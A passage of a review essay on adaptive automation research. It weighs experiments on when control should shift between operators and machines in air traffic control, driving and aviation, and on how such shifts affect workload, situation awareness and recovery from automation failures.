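A follow-up by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues in 2011 was less favourable to adaptive automation. Students did better with more automation whether the load was light or heavy, and under heavy load the shifts in automation harmed performance. The researchers thought the shifts distracted people who were already very busy. If so, adaptive automation can do the most harm under heavy load, which is when designers intend it to help.

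De Visser and Parasuraman reported a more encouraging result the same year. Students used several uncrewed vehicles to detect targets, and the adaptive aid came on only when they had many vehicles to control. Detection did not differ among the manual, static and adaptive conditions, but workload was lower in the adaptive condition than in the other two.

An adaptive system can be worth having even if it performs no better than a static one. If it performed equally well while leaving people to do the work themselves in quiet periods, they would keep some of the practice that Bainbridge worried they would lose. De Visser's non-significant difference is compatible with equal performance but does not establish it.

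### Matching the aid to the demand

One possible reason for the disagreement is that some aids help with the wrong part of the job. In a 2005 simulation of air traffic control, Kaber and colleagues applied adaptive automation separately to acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A secondary task, watching a gauge, triggered the automation. Students cleared aircraft for landing more successfully when the automation helped them acquire information or act than when it helped them analyse or decide.

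Some stages may be easier to hand over to a machine. A person can let a machine collect data without much thought, but has to understand its decision before relying on it. Or automation may have helped at the stages where this job demanded the most work. Kaber's experiment cannot separate these explanations, because every student did the same job.

Taylor (2012), in *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*, tested the second explanation with a job whose demands were mainly visual. Sixty students remotely drove a simulated ground robot along a route, watched its video for armed people and watched a map for icons that appeared, vanished or moved. One group had an aid that beeped whenever the map changed. The other had an aid that took over the driving, the least demanding part of the job.

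Students who had the beep correctly identified about 55% of map changes, compared with 42% for those who had the driving aid. The beep group also reported more effort and time pressure, perhaps because the beep made them aware of changes they would otherwise have missed.

Students did worse on the map task with the adaptive versions of both aids than with the static versions. Correct identifications fell from about 60% with the static beep to 50% with the adaptive one, and from 43% to 41% with the driving aid. Workload, judged from the students' heart rate variability, fell with the adaptive beep and rose with the adaptive driving aid. Taylor calls adaptive driving automation "clearly detrimental", which is stronger than these results justify. The loss on the map task was small, the workload questionnaires did not show the rise, and students detected slightly more threats in the video with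 adaptive help.

O'Hara and Higgins cite a 2013 article, on what appears to be the same experiment, as evidence that adaptive aid matched to the demand produced better performance than static aid. The thesis reports that making the beep adaptive reduced both performance and workload. The experiment therefore supports choosing an aid that fits the demand, but does not show that such an aid works better when it is adaptive.

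It was also a poor test of good timing. Light and heavy periods mostly lasted six minutes, and the aid followed each change three minutes later, to imitate the time a system might need to detect it. The aid was therefore on for half of the heavy time and half of the light time, so it matched the workload no better than chance. The static beep was on throughout, so its advantage on the map task is not surprising.

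### The cost of switching

The other likely reason for the disagreement is that a shift places a demand on the person even when the help is useful. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi studied this in 2007 with the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling blocks to fit them together. The automation showed where the current block would land. In some trials it switched on or off partway through, on a schedule.

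Shifts in either direction disrupted the mental rotation that the game requires. At the highest difficulty, players did better when the shift went from manual to automatic than the other way round. At the lowest difficulty the reverse was true, and at the middle level the direction made no significant difference. Adaptive automation relies on this pattern, since it provides help when the task is hard and withdraws it when the task is easy. But the shifts followed a schedule, so they may have come at worse moments than shifts timed by a good trigger.

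A shift improves performance only if the help lasts long enough to make up for the time lost in switching. Suppose screening by software lets the search operator review four more pictures a minute, but each shift takes up the time for six pictures while the operator works out what the software has already done. Taking over and handing back together take up the time for twelve pictures, so the help has to last more than three minutes to increase the number reviewed. This gives designers another reason to set a minimum holding time.

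Switching is also harder in some tasks than in others. Prinzel's students took back a joystick about every 28 seconds and still tracked well, because they could see the whole state of the task at a glance. An operator who takes back an image search from software has to find out which pictures it has cleared and which it has only set aside. Laboratory tasks with little to remember will therefore make frequent switching look easier than it would be in many real jobs.

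Disruption from switching fits the Reinerman-Jones result well, since her students had little spare capacity to handle a change. But it cannot explain most of Taylor's result, because the aid changed state only three times in 24 minutes.

### The overall verdict

In their 2020 review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improves task performance, with exceptions that the research could not explain. They mainly suspected a poor fit between the aid and the task. They also stressed that comparing adaptive automation only with manual work cannot show that adaptation itself helps, but their general conclusion draws partly on studies that made only that comparison. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that performance is usually better with adaptive automation than with manual work, and sometimes better than with static automation.

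They expect adaptive automation to produce less workload than manual control but more than static automation. However, Parasuraman's experiment, Calhoun's first and de Visser's all found less workload with adaptive than with static automation, and Cosenzo's found no difference. Adaptive automation could still plausibly produce more workload when shifts are frequent or the aid fits badly, but that was not the usual result.

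O'Hara and Higgins warn against applying these findings directly to a control room. Most participants were students with little training, working on desktop simulations that left out much of the real job. Professionals approach such tasks differently, and they work in crews, so a change in automation that suits one operator may confuse a colleague. The sessions were also short. Parasuraman's experiment took about two hours per person, including missions in all three conditions. Over several months, operators might learn to anticipate the changes and lose less time to them, or might plan their work around automated help that is not always available.

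A more recent meta-analysis, by Johnson (2025) in *Teaming With Technology*, does not resolve these problems. It pooled 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 and measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Adaptive automation improved performance by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and reduced workload by 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75). The performance effect would put the average person with adaptive automation ahead of about 64% of the comparison group.

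However, the comparison group combines manual work with static automation. A large gain over manual work and no gain over static automation could produce the same average. Johnson also includes systems in which the person makes the changes. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, so other researchers cannot separate the comparisons and recalculate the effects.

Evidence from working operations is still missing. Johnson notes that laboratory studies can rarely measure outcomes such as accident rates and recommends coordinated replication in simulators as the next step.

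## Who should decide when control shifts

The adaptive systems in these experiments started changes themselves. Designers could instead have let the person control the same aids, as in adaptable automation, and researchers have argued since the 1980s over which approach is better. The dispute is about who should start a change and who should be able to stop one. These powers can be separated, so that the system starts changes and the person can cancel them.

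### The case for the person

Operators often know things the system does not measure. In the coastal search, the operator may know that a lifeboat crew is holding an exercise near the harbour, so the forty unopened pictures from there can wait. A system that only counts unopened pictures would take over the screening anyway.

When control shifts without anyone requesting it, people can also be unsure which tasks the machine has taken over, as Enstrom and Rouse warned. An operator who ordered the change knows when and why it happened.

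Choosing when to shift control also gives people a reason to keep up with the work. To decide whether to hand the pictures to the software, the operator has to know how many are waiting and how well the software has been doing. Calhoun's performance-triggered system did better than static automation in 2011, but in 2022 Calhoun argued for adaptable automation, in which the operator chooses when control shifts.

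The best-known proposal on this side is delegation (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007). The person assigns work to the machine in as much or as little detail as they like, as a supervisor would with a capable subordinate. The search operator might order a search of the bay and leave the routes to the software, or might also tell one aircraft to stay below the cloud. Miller and Parasuraman compared this to a sports team's playbook, in which a short call stands for a whole plan that everyone knows. In the version that Perceptronics Solutions (2007) described, the operator and the automation share a common language for tasks, and the operator chooses when to assign them. Calhoun, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control*, extended the idea to one operator supervising several aircraft.

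Delegation lets operators choose their own balance between workload and predictability, but Miller and Parasuraman acknowledged that choosing also takes effort. A machine that makes more decisions itself saves the operator work but is harder to predict, while one that waits for instructions is predictable but adds work.

### The case for the machine

People have to make that effort when they are already busy. Rouse wrote in 1988 that the aid would probably have to start the change, because the person who needs help already has too much to do (quoted in Prinzel, 2003, *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*).

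Overload is the mildest form of this problem. A distracted driver does not know that the car ahead has braked, one who has misjudged a gap sees no need for help, and an unconscious pilot cannot ask for it. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, therefore reject the principle that the person must always have final authority. They point out that even someone who understands a situation perfectly may have no time to act. They also argue that it may be unwise to blame that person for the accident just because they were formally in charge.

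Delegation can partly solve this. Before the flight, the operator could tell the software to take over the pictures whenever thirty are waiting. The software would then apply the operator's rule, so the operator wouldn't have to ask for help while busy. However, people can only delegate for situations they foresee, so this doesn't help a driver who is about to make an unforeseen mistake.

The case for letting the machine decide also depends on whether it can recognise when someone needs help. It is doubtful that it can do this for workload, since Ruff and colleagues found that changes triggered by performance did no better than changes made on a timer. Emergency braking is an easier problem because a car can measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and detect directly whether the driver is pressing the brake.

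### Missing actions and wrong actions

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, distinguishes two kinds of driver error that a car's computer can detect. In an omission, the driver fails to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply. In a commission, the driver does something inappropriate for the situation, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. The computer can warn the driver of either error, or it can intervene by braking or resisting the steering.

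Inagaki and Sheridan compared warning and acting mathematically. For a driver who has failed to brake, the chances of preventing an accident are:

P(prevented by warning) = P(danger detected) × P(missing action detected) × P(driver responds)

P(prevented by automatic braking) = P(danger detected) × P(missing action detected)

Automatic braking cannot do worse on this measure, because it does not depend on the driver's response. The model assumes that the brakes work whenever the computer applies them.

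The model gives these chances only for moments of real danger. Suppose that in 100,000 moments of following another car, the car ahead brakes hard 100 times while the driver is looking away. The computer detects 95% of these dangers and always correctly detects whether the driver is braking, and drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents 95 collisions and warnings prevent 76. But if the computer also wrongly detects danger in 1% of the 99,900 safe moments, it will give about 1,000 unnecessary beeps or, with automatic braking, make about 1,000 emergency stops on a clear road, any of which could cause a rear-end collision. If it wrongly detected danger only once in 10,000 safe moments, automatic braking would cause about ten needless stops and prevent 19 more collisions than warnings would.

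These figures are invented, but they show that the case for automatic braking depends heavily on the false alarm rate. The computer can reduce false alarms by collecting evidence until the last possible moment. This favours braking automatically over warning the driver, because a warning that late leaves the driver little time to react.

Wrong actions are harder to judge because the computer has to infer a lane change before it happens, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and drivers disagree about which gaps are safe. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish soft protection, which stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver override it, from hard protection, which blocks the manoeuvre. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but when the computer is wrong it also blocks a safe manoeuvre. In *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる* (2018), an essay on whether machines can prevent accidents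 caused by human error, Inagaki accepts hard protection only if the machine's judgement is guaranteed to be right. He imagines a full petrol tanker braking suddenly just ahead, too close for the driver to stop. Swerving into the next lane might then be the lesser risk even with a car approaching, and hard protection would prevent it.

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator in *Support by Warning or by Action* (2007) and *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (2008), using a computer that never misjudged the traffic or the driver. Automatic action prevented accidents better when drivers disregarded the warnings. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a system that prevented them from changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine take an action they have failed to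 take, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do.

That is plausible, since automatic braking serves a goal the driver already has, while blocking a lane change overrides a decision they have just made. But the drivers may have objected mainly because they did not understand what was happening. *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) reports that people did not always appreciate an intervention when they failed to understand its purpose, even though the automation greatly reduced accidents.

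Later results also suggest that drivers do not always mind being overruled. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared a warning, soft protection and hard protection for avoiding a car in the driver's blind spot. Hard protection prevented collisions better than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two. In Itoh and Inagaki's 2014 study, drivers accepted hard protection as readily as soft, although some accounts of the study describe hard protection as the least acceptable. Drivers may object less to being overruled about a car they could not see than about one they had judged for themselves, but these experiments did not test this.

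### Commanded and automatic changes compared

Kidwell and colleagues compared adaptable with adaptive automation in a 2012 simulation with several uncrewed vehicles. People performed better and were more confident in their decisions when they made the changes themselves, but their workload was higher. This fits the trade-off that Miller and Parasuraman described.

In the same year, Sauer, Kao and Wastell had 36 people run a simulated industrial process in noisy and quiet conditions. One group chose when control shifted. For a second group, events triggered the shifts, and for a third, the person's performance did. No group performed clearly better than the others. The people who chose for themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those with the performance trigger reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety, so automatic shifts do not always spare people effort.

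In 2013, Li and colleagues found that a hybrid did best, with the system able to reallocate tasks by itself and the person able to override it.

More choice does not always help, however. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much information the automation gave about itself, but the operators were no more accurate than with a fixed setting.

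All three comparisons of who starts the change tested people who were awake and able to operate the controls. They can show whether choosing is worth the effort for such operators, but they can't test the argument that some people are in no condition to choose.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

That argument applies to fighter aircraft. Pilots can black out when hard turns drain blood from their brains, and even conscious pilots may become disoriented or focus on a target for too long. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

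The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the aircraft has barely enough room left to pull up, the system rolls it upright and climbs at about five times the force of gravity. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the system gives control back, usually within seconds. A conscious pilot can override it.

In 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The aircraft's automatic system pulled it out of the dive, and he survived.

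The arguments for letting the person decide are much weaker here. Pilots do have reasons to fly low that the computer has no information about, and a system that stepped in early would constantly interfere with them. The designers therefore made it wait until after an attentive pilot would have pulled up. They also ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions. The manoeuvre is unlikely to confuse a trained pilot for long, because it always has the same purpose and lasts only a few seconds. Its short duration also means it does little to disengage the pilot from flying.

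The system also avoids the hardest problem in adaptive automation, which is estimating the operator's state. It only has to calculate where the aircraft is heading, regardless of whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

Its success is therefore little evidence about how well systems that respond to workload would do. Pilots want to avoid hitting the ground, but an operator may have good reasons to keep handling the pictures, and would lose that task for minutes rather than seconds.

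### Consent, veto and override

Many systems divide the authority to shift control between person and machine. The main arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing, and in how much time the person is assumed to have.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Time assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The machine does not act | Enough to check and approve |
| Veto with a time limit | The machine acts when the limit expires | Enough to check and object |
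| Immediate action with override | The machine acts and continues | None beforehand, but enough to correct a mistake |
| Immediate action without override | The machine acts and continues | None |

Consent and veto are levels five and six on Sheridan's scale. For emergencies, Inagaki and Itoh use an extra level, 6.5, at which the machine announces its action as it starts. This leaves no time for a veto but reduces the surprise. Inagaki and colleagues found that drivers accepted actions started by the machine as long as no such surprises could occur. Some steps do not need an announcement. Inagaki and Itoh describe a car that silently prepares its emergency brakes when the driver keeps looking at the mirrors. This preparation affects the driver only if the car ahead then brakes.

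Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, compared consent with veto among 40 drivers in a simulator. The automated car approached a queue moving at 20 km/h while traffic in the next lane moved at 60 km/h. Under consent, the car overtook only if the driver pressed a button within six seconds, whereas under veto it overtook after six seconds unless the driver pressed the button to cancel.

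When the car needed the driver's consent to overtake, 36 drivers gave it. When the car would overtake unless the driver vetoed it, 15 drivers cancelled the manoeuvre and 25 let it go ahead, so making automatic overtaking the default led to less of it. Drivers complained that six seconds was too short to decide with faster cars passing. The results show no significant difference in trust or acceptance between the two versions, although Muslim and colleagues say in their abstract that drivers trusted and accepted the consent version more.

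Some drivers consented without checking the road. Eleven pressed the button without looking in the mirror, while six failed to look before the car overtook in the veto version. People can also approve an AI agent's actions without checking them. There was no emergency, and a driver who did nothing in the consent version stayed in the slow lane, but requiring consent is a poor arrangement when doing nothing is dangerous.

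An override may not give people much real authority either. Guidelines from Japan's government-backed Advanced Safety Vehicle project require that drivers be able to override an assistance system while it is acting. But Inagaki points out that emergency braking is over within a few seconds, and thinks it unrealistic to expect a driver to notice a mistake, decide what to do and intervene in that time. The override is more useful in cruise control, where the driver has longer to watch the system and step in.

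A system can also take more control when the danger is greater. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2020) tested one that stiffened the steering wheel when another car was partly visible ahead, but disconnected the wheel and took over steering when the car was in the blind spot. Over a month, 42 drivers drove first without the system and then with it. Collisions fell significantly as soon as drivers had the system, while their trust and understanding improved later, with practice and training. All the drivers went through the stages in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator.

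In earlier work, Muslim and Itoh found that drivers sometimes misunderstood how strongly such a system was intervening and steered against it, which led to many collisions. Varying the authority avoids using hard protection where soft protection would be enough, but drivers then have to know how much control they have at each moment.

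## Situation awareness and the operator outside the control loop

A driver who steers against a collision-avoidance system may see the road clearly but misjudge what the system is doing. Losing track of the road is a different problem and needs a different remedy, so researchers have to find out which part of the situation a person has lost track of.

### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, the engineer whose work shaped most later research on situation awareness, divided it into perception, comprehension and projection. In the coastal search, perception is noticing that one aircraft has 30% of its fuel left. Comprehension is realising that it is flying into a headwind and using fuel faster than planned. Projection is predicting that it will have to turn back in twelve minutes, with the harbour mouth still unsearched. Comprehension and projection depend on perception, but an operator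 can read every gauge correctly and still fail to predict what will happen next.

Endsley's method for measuring awareness works only in a simulator. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the displays and asks questions, such as where the third aircraft is, which aircraft has the least fuel for its distance from home, and which will reach the edge of its search area first. The simulator holds the right answers, so the experimenter can score each level of awareness separately before restarting the mission.

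Questioning operators with their displays hidden is more reliable than asking them to rate their own awareness, because someone who has missed a fact usually doesn't know they missed it. However, this method tests memory, so an operator who never memorises fuel levels but always looks them up in time will score badly. Francis Durso and colleagues developed an alternative that leaves the displays visible and times the answers, on the reasoning that a well-informed person answers quickly. But answering the questions adds to a busy operator's work.

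Many experiments measure only whether people notice when the automation fails. Noticing failures matters more in practice than a quiz score, but it measures awareness only indirectly, because someone might understand the situation well and still miss a brief fault, or catch the fault by luck.

### Complacency and mode confusion

A person who is out of the loop has lost track of an automated process and is slow to take it over. Endsley and Kiris described this in 1995 as the loss of one or more levels of situation awareness. Complacency often leads to this loss, but it concerns how often people check the process rather than what they know about it.

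*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew et al., 2019) found that most definitions of complacency involve a person who monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. Some researchers infer complacency only when somebody misses a failure, which Merritt and colleagues consider somewhat circular. The alternative is to compare how often the person checks with an optimal rate. Suppose the search software overlooks a boat once in 2,000 pictures, and the operator spot-checks one picture in ten. The operator will miss nine out of ten of the software's errors. Whether that is complacent depends on the consequences of missing a boat and on what else the operator had to do.

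Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence in 1993. In their flight simulation, people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that people detected over 70% of engine faults when they did the engine task themselves, and substantially fewer when the automation did it. This difference disappeared when watching the automation was their only task, and was greatest when the automation was highly reliable and its reliability never varied.

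Complacency seems to be more a way of dividing limited attention than a form of laziness, and it can be sensible when the machine is very reliable. Eye-tracking studies support this, since people who miss failures look at the automated process less. But when other researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, people still missed failures, so looking at a display is not enough to ensure that people notice them.

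Mode confusion is a mistake about which mode a machine is in. The mode determines how the machine carries out a command, so the same number entered in two modes can have very different results. Investigators of the 1992 airliner crash near Mont Sainte-Odile in France thought the pilots had probably entered a descent figure in the wrong units, which made the aircraft descend far more steeply than they intended. Gouraud and colleagues blame the cockpit design, which showed the unit at the selection button but not on the display.

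A crew can misunderstand the automation's mode even while checking their instruments diligently. More frequent checks would help a complacent operator, but an operator who has misunderstood the mode may misread the display again.

### Who is doing what now

When automation is static, people can learn the division of work once. Adaptive automation changes that division, so operators must perceive, understand and anticipate it along with everything else that changes. If either the operator or the software can screen the pictures from each of four aircraft, that one task can be divided in 2⁴ = 16 ways. The operator needs to know which division applies now and, preferably, which will apply next.

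People can lose track of who is doing which task even when the division changes only once. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were preoccupied with a warning light and believed the autopilot was still holding their altitude after it had stopped. Nobody took over, and the aircraft descended slowly into the ground in clear weather.

Drivers now face the same problem. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, point out that a car's official automation level stays fixed while its features switch on and off during a drive. They argue that drivers need to understand their "moment-to-moment responsibilities", and that the level in use at a given moment matters more to everyday safety than the official one.

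Announcing each shift in tasks helps the operator notice it, but the operator still has to catch up with what the software has done. The adaptive system may therefore improve the operator's awareness of the search by giving them work to do, while making it harder to keep track of who is doing what. A test with questions only about boats and fuel would detect the improvement but not the added difficulty.

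### Taking over after a failure

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. The system's authority ranged from none to full automation. When it failed, people who had worked with more automation took longer to decide on their own, and the slower groups also had lower situation awareness.

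People using full automation perceived the basic facts about as well as those working manually, but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Their explanation fits Bainbridge's argument that people cannot stay aware of a process just by watching it, and it suggests that better displays alone will not solve the problem.

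Being in control does not always help people notice faults, though. In a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no visibility. They took longer to detect a failure in the part of the steering they were controlling by hand, perhaps because flying it took up the attention they needed to notice the fault. In Wickens and Kessel's laboratory work, by contrast, people removed from control responded more slowly and less accurately. Manual work gives people more information about the process but leaves them less capacity to examine it, and which effect is stronger depends on the task.

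In *The Effects of Level of Automation and Adaptive Automation on Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload in a Dynamic Control Task*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both the level of automation and how much of the time it was on. People alternated between manual control and automation, which was on for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, while also monitoring a gauge. The level of automation was the main influence on awareness and on performance of the control task. Awareness was best at intermediate levels, but performance was best at low levels. More time under automation mainly lowered the workload people reported and helped them monitor the gauge.

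The experiment is often cited in support of adaptive automation. It shows that people can have better awareness without performing better, and that the length of the automated periods matters. But the switches followed a schedule and did not respond to the operator's state, so the experiment can't show whether a system that detects a drop in awareness would help.

### The routine-failure trade-off

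*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to examine the effects of raising the degree of automation. Routine performance clearly improved while the automation worked, and workload fell, though less consistently. But situation awareness got worse, and so did performance after the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

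The harm was most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. If the search software also decides which aircraft should go back for a second look, the operator can skip thinking that through, and then won't have the results of that thinking when the software stops.

Whether the trade-off is worth making depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that a more automated search system scores 10 points more per search than a less automated one when it works, but 200 points less when it fails. If *p* is the proportion of searches in which it fails, its average advantage is:

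10 × (1 − *p*) − 200 × *p*

The advantage is zero when *p* = 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%. On average, the more automated system is ahead by 7.9 points if the automation fails in 1% of searches and behind by 11 points if the automation fails in 10%.

These figures are invented, and Onnasch and colleagues do not provide real ones, because they summarised the results by statistical significance rather than by size. The calculation also treats the loss from each failure as fixed, but people check a very reliable system less, so a rarer failure may do more damage. An average is also a poor guide when one failure can kill hundreds of people. With one failure in 1,000 searches, the more automated system would still score higher on average unless each failure lost nearly 10,000 points, but a rescue service might reasonably refuse that risk.

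### Evidence from control rooms

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they did not find the trade-off when they tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator.

Jamieson and Skraaning also had theoretical reasons to doubt it. In an earlier exchange with Kaber about levels of automation, they argued that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind rather than degree. If a complex system's behaviour emerges from interactions that nobody can predict, researchers cannot predict how its operators will perform by adding up results from simpler tasks. They preferred to build design principles from observations of complex work.

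Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in the same journal that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation it used and the way it assessed awareness, and pointed out that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show one half of the trade-off. They added that the sample might have been too small to detect an effect, and that the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off.

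These are serious objections to the conclusion that the trade-off is absent, but they don't show that it exists in control rooms. A nuclear crew has several trained people, many alarms and often more time than a participant using a desktop simulator, and any of these might reduce the harm from a failure. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens had already defended the model's usefulness to designers against Kaber's criticisms, simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others. Designers can reasonably assume the trade-off exists by default, but they should still measure it in their own system before relying on its size.

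### Returning a task for ten minutes

If passive monitoring causes the loss, an adaptive system might prevent it by occasionally handing the task back to the operator. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports the best-known test of this idea.

Participants completed three 30-minute simulated flight sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand throughout, while automation handled the engine task and they watched it for failures. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, after 40 minutes with the automation. In another, participants took over at that point only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. The control groups never did the engine task by hand.

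All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the task manually for ten minutes. When the automation was back on, both detected significantly more failures than before, and the improvement continued into the later blocks of the experiment. This benefit from a short manual spell is encouraging.

The study by Parasuraman and colleagues supports systems triggered by operator state less strongly than it appears to. They called the first group's allocation "model-based", but everyone in that group got the task at the same time, regardless of their state, so a timer could have made the same allocation. The other group's trigger did use individual performance, but it acted only once, at a fixed point. Since monitoring was poor in every group, the trigger probably selected many of the people a timer would have selected anyway. The study had no yoked group, so it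 could not separate the value of the period of manual control from the value of its timing.

It is also unclear why detection improved. The period of manual control may have restored people's understanding of the engines, reminded them what a fault looked like, or signalled that the engine task mattered. Measuring failure detection can't separate these explanations, but pausing the simulation to question people might have.

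*Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013) reports a later experiment that did not find the effect. It used old and new versions of a standard set of flight-like tasks on two kinds of screen. Four groups did the monitoring task manually for a period halfway through, and a fifth did not. The manual period had no significant effect, although monitoring differed significantly between the two versions of the tasks. With 60 people in five groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but its result is a reason not to treat the 1996 finding as settled.

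Avril, Cegarra and colleagues tracked where people looked over 90 minutes. Without manual spells, people looked at the automated task less and less if the automation never failed, and more and more if it never worked. Manual spells made both changes much smaller. This is evidence that manual work keeps people's attention steadier, but looking less at automation that never fails is not an error, and these spells also followed a plan.

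Manual spells also have a drawback, because the operator loses the benefit of the automation while they last. In the invented search example, suppose that operators work by hand for ten minutes in every ninety, performing at the level of the less automated system, and that this practice halves the loss from a failure to 100 points. If the automation fails in 1% of searches, the average advantage stays at about 7.9 points, so manual work brings no gain. If it fails in 4%, manual work raises the advantage from 1.6 points to about 5. Regular manual work is therefore most useful when the automation is good enough to use but still fails fairly often.

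### A vigilance trigger for air traffic control

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) tested a system that responded to the operator's state. Fourteen professional Italian air traffic controllers managed simulated traffic at Munich airport with a level of automation expected decades from now. They had little to do except watch and step in if aircraft came too close to each other.

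A program estimated each controller's vigilance from EEG. It learned from a 15-minute calibration, treating the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. Every five minutes during the test, the system reviewed the recent scores and chose between two levels of automation. If vigilance had been mostly low, the controllers had to accept aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand. The system also enlarged their sector, asked them questions about the traffic and highlighted aircraft they had not looked at for a while.

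Each controller worked for 45 minutes with this adaptive system and 45 minutes with the automation fixed at the high level. Average vigilance fell by 49.9% between the first and last five minutes under fixed automation, compared with 21.4% under adaptive automation. Controllers spent 60% of the time in low vigilance under fixed automation and 39% under adaptive automation.

However, the same EEG score both triggered the change and measured its success. Handling traffic by hand may change brain activity whether or not it makes people better at noticing trouble. Eye tracking, a more independent measure, showed that the controllers looked at new aircraft slightly sooner with the adaptive system (p = 0.045). But that system also directed their attention to aircraft they had neglected, which could explain the difference. Neither reported workload nor mind wandering differed significantly.

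Di Flumeri and colleagues write in their abstract that performance measures confirmed the results, but they explain in their discussion that they could not measure the controllers' performance because the automation required so few actions. They also acknowledge that they had no condition with randomly timed changes. Four of them worked for BrainSigns, a company whose business is measuring mental states, so independent replication would be especially useful. The study makes it plausible that active work keeps controllers more alert, but it does not show that they would detect a failure sooner, or that changes triggered by EEG were better timed than changes triggered by a timer would be.

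### Distracted drivers

Handing work to an inattentive person can also be dangerous. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive Automation: Automatically (Dis)engaging Automation During Visually Distracted Driving*, compared two opposite responses to distraction. Thirty-one people drove a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h and had to change a CD six times on each drive.

In the backup condition, people steered by hand, and automation took over when they looked away from the screen for more than 1.5 seconds. In the forced condition, automation steered until people looked away for that long, and then they had to steer. Cabrall and colleagues note that many partly automated cars of 2017, like the forced condition, returned control to drivers who stopped paying attention. The table gives the median for each measure.

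| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| The same, while steering by hand | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Rated workload | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

The forced condition had the best overall average because flawless automation steered for 76% of the time. But when people had to steer, they did worse than in either of the other conditions. Their largest errors were significantly greater than with the backup, though not significantly greater than in manual driving. This was partly because the steering wheel was disconnected while the automation drove, so the car swerved if the wheel was off-centre at the handover. Twenty-two people preferred the backup, eight preferred manual driving and one preferred the forced condition.

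The drivers were still holding a CD when control returned to them, and their attention did not come back in time. The air traffic controllers had nothing else to do and had minutes to settle into the work, whereas the drivers were busy with another task and needed to steer within a second or two. A low attention reading is therefore not enough to decide whether to return a task. The decision must also take into account why attention is low and how soon the person must act.

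Backup steering protected drivers while they were distracted, but they also looked away more when they had it. The automation never failed during the experiment, so the experiment could not measure how much harm that extra inattention would have done in a failure. It also did not measure situation awareness. The results support using backup steering to protect against a short distraction, but not to keep drivers in the loop.

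O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation helps operators recognise and recover from automation failures, though they call the research limited. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that periods of manual work can improve later monitoring, though they did not in every study. There is little evidence that timing these periods by the operator's state works better than following a schedule.

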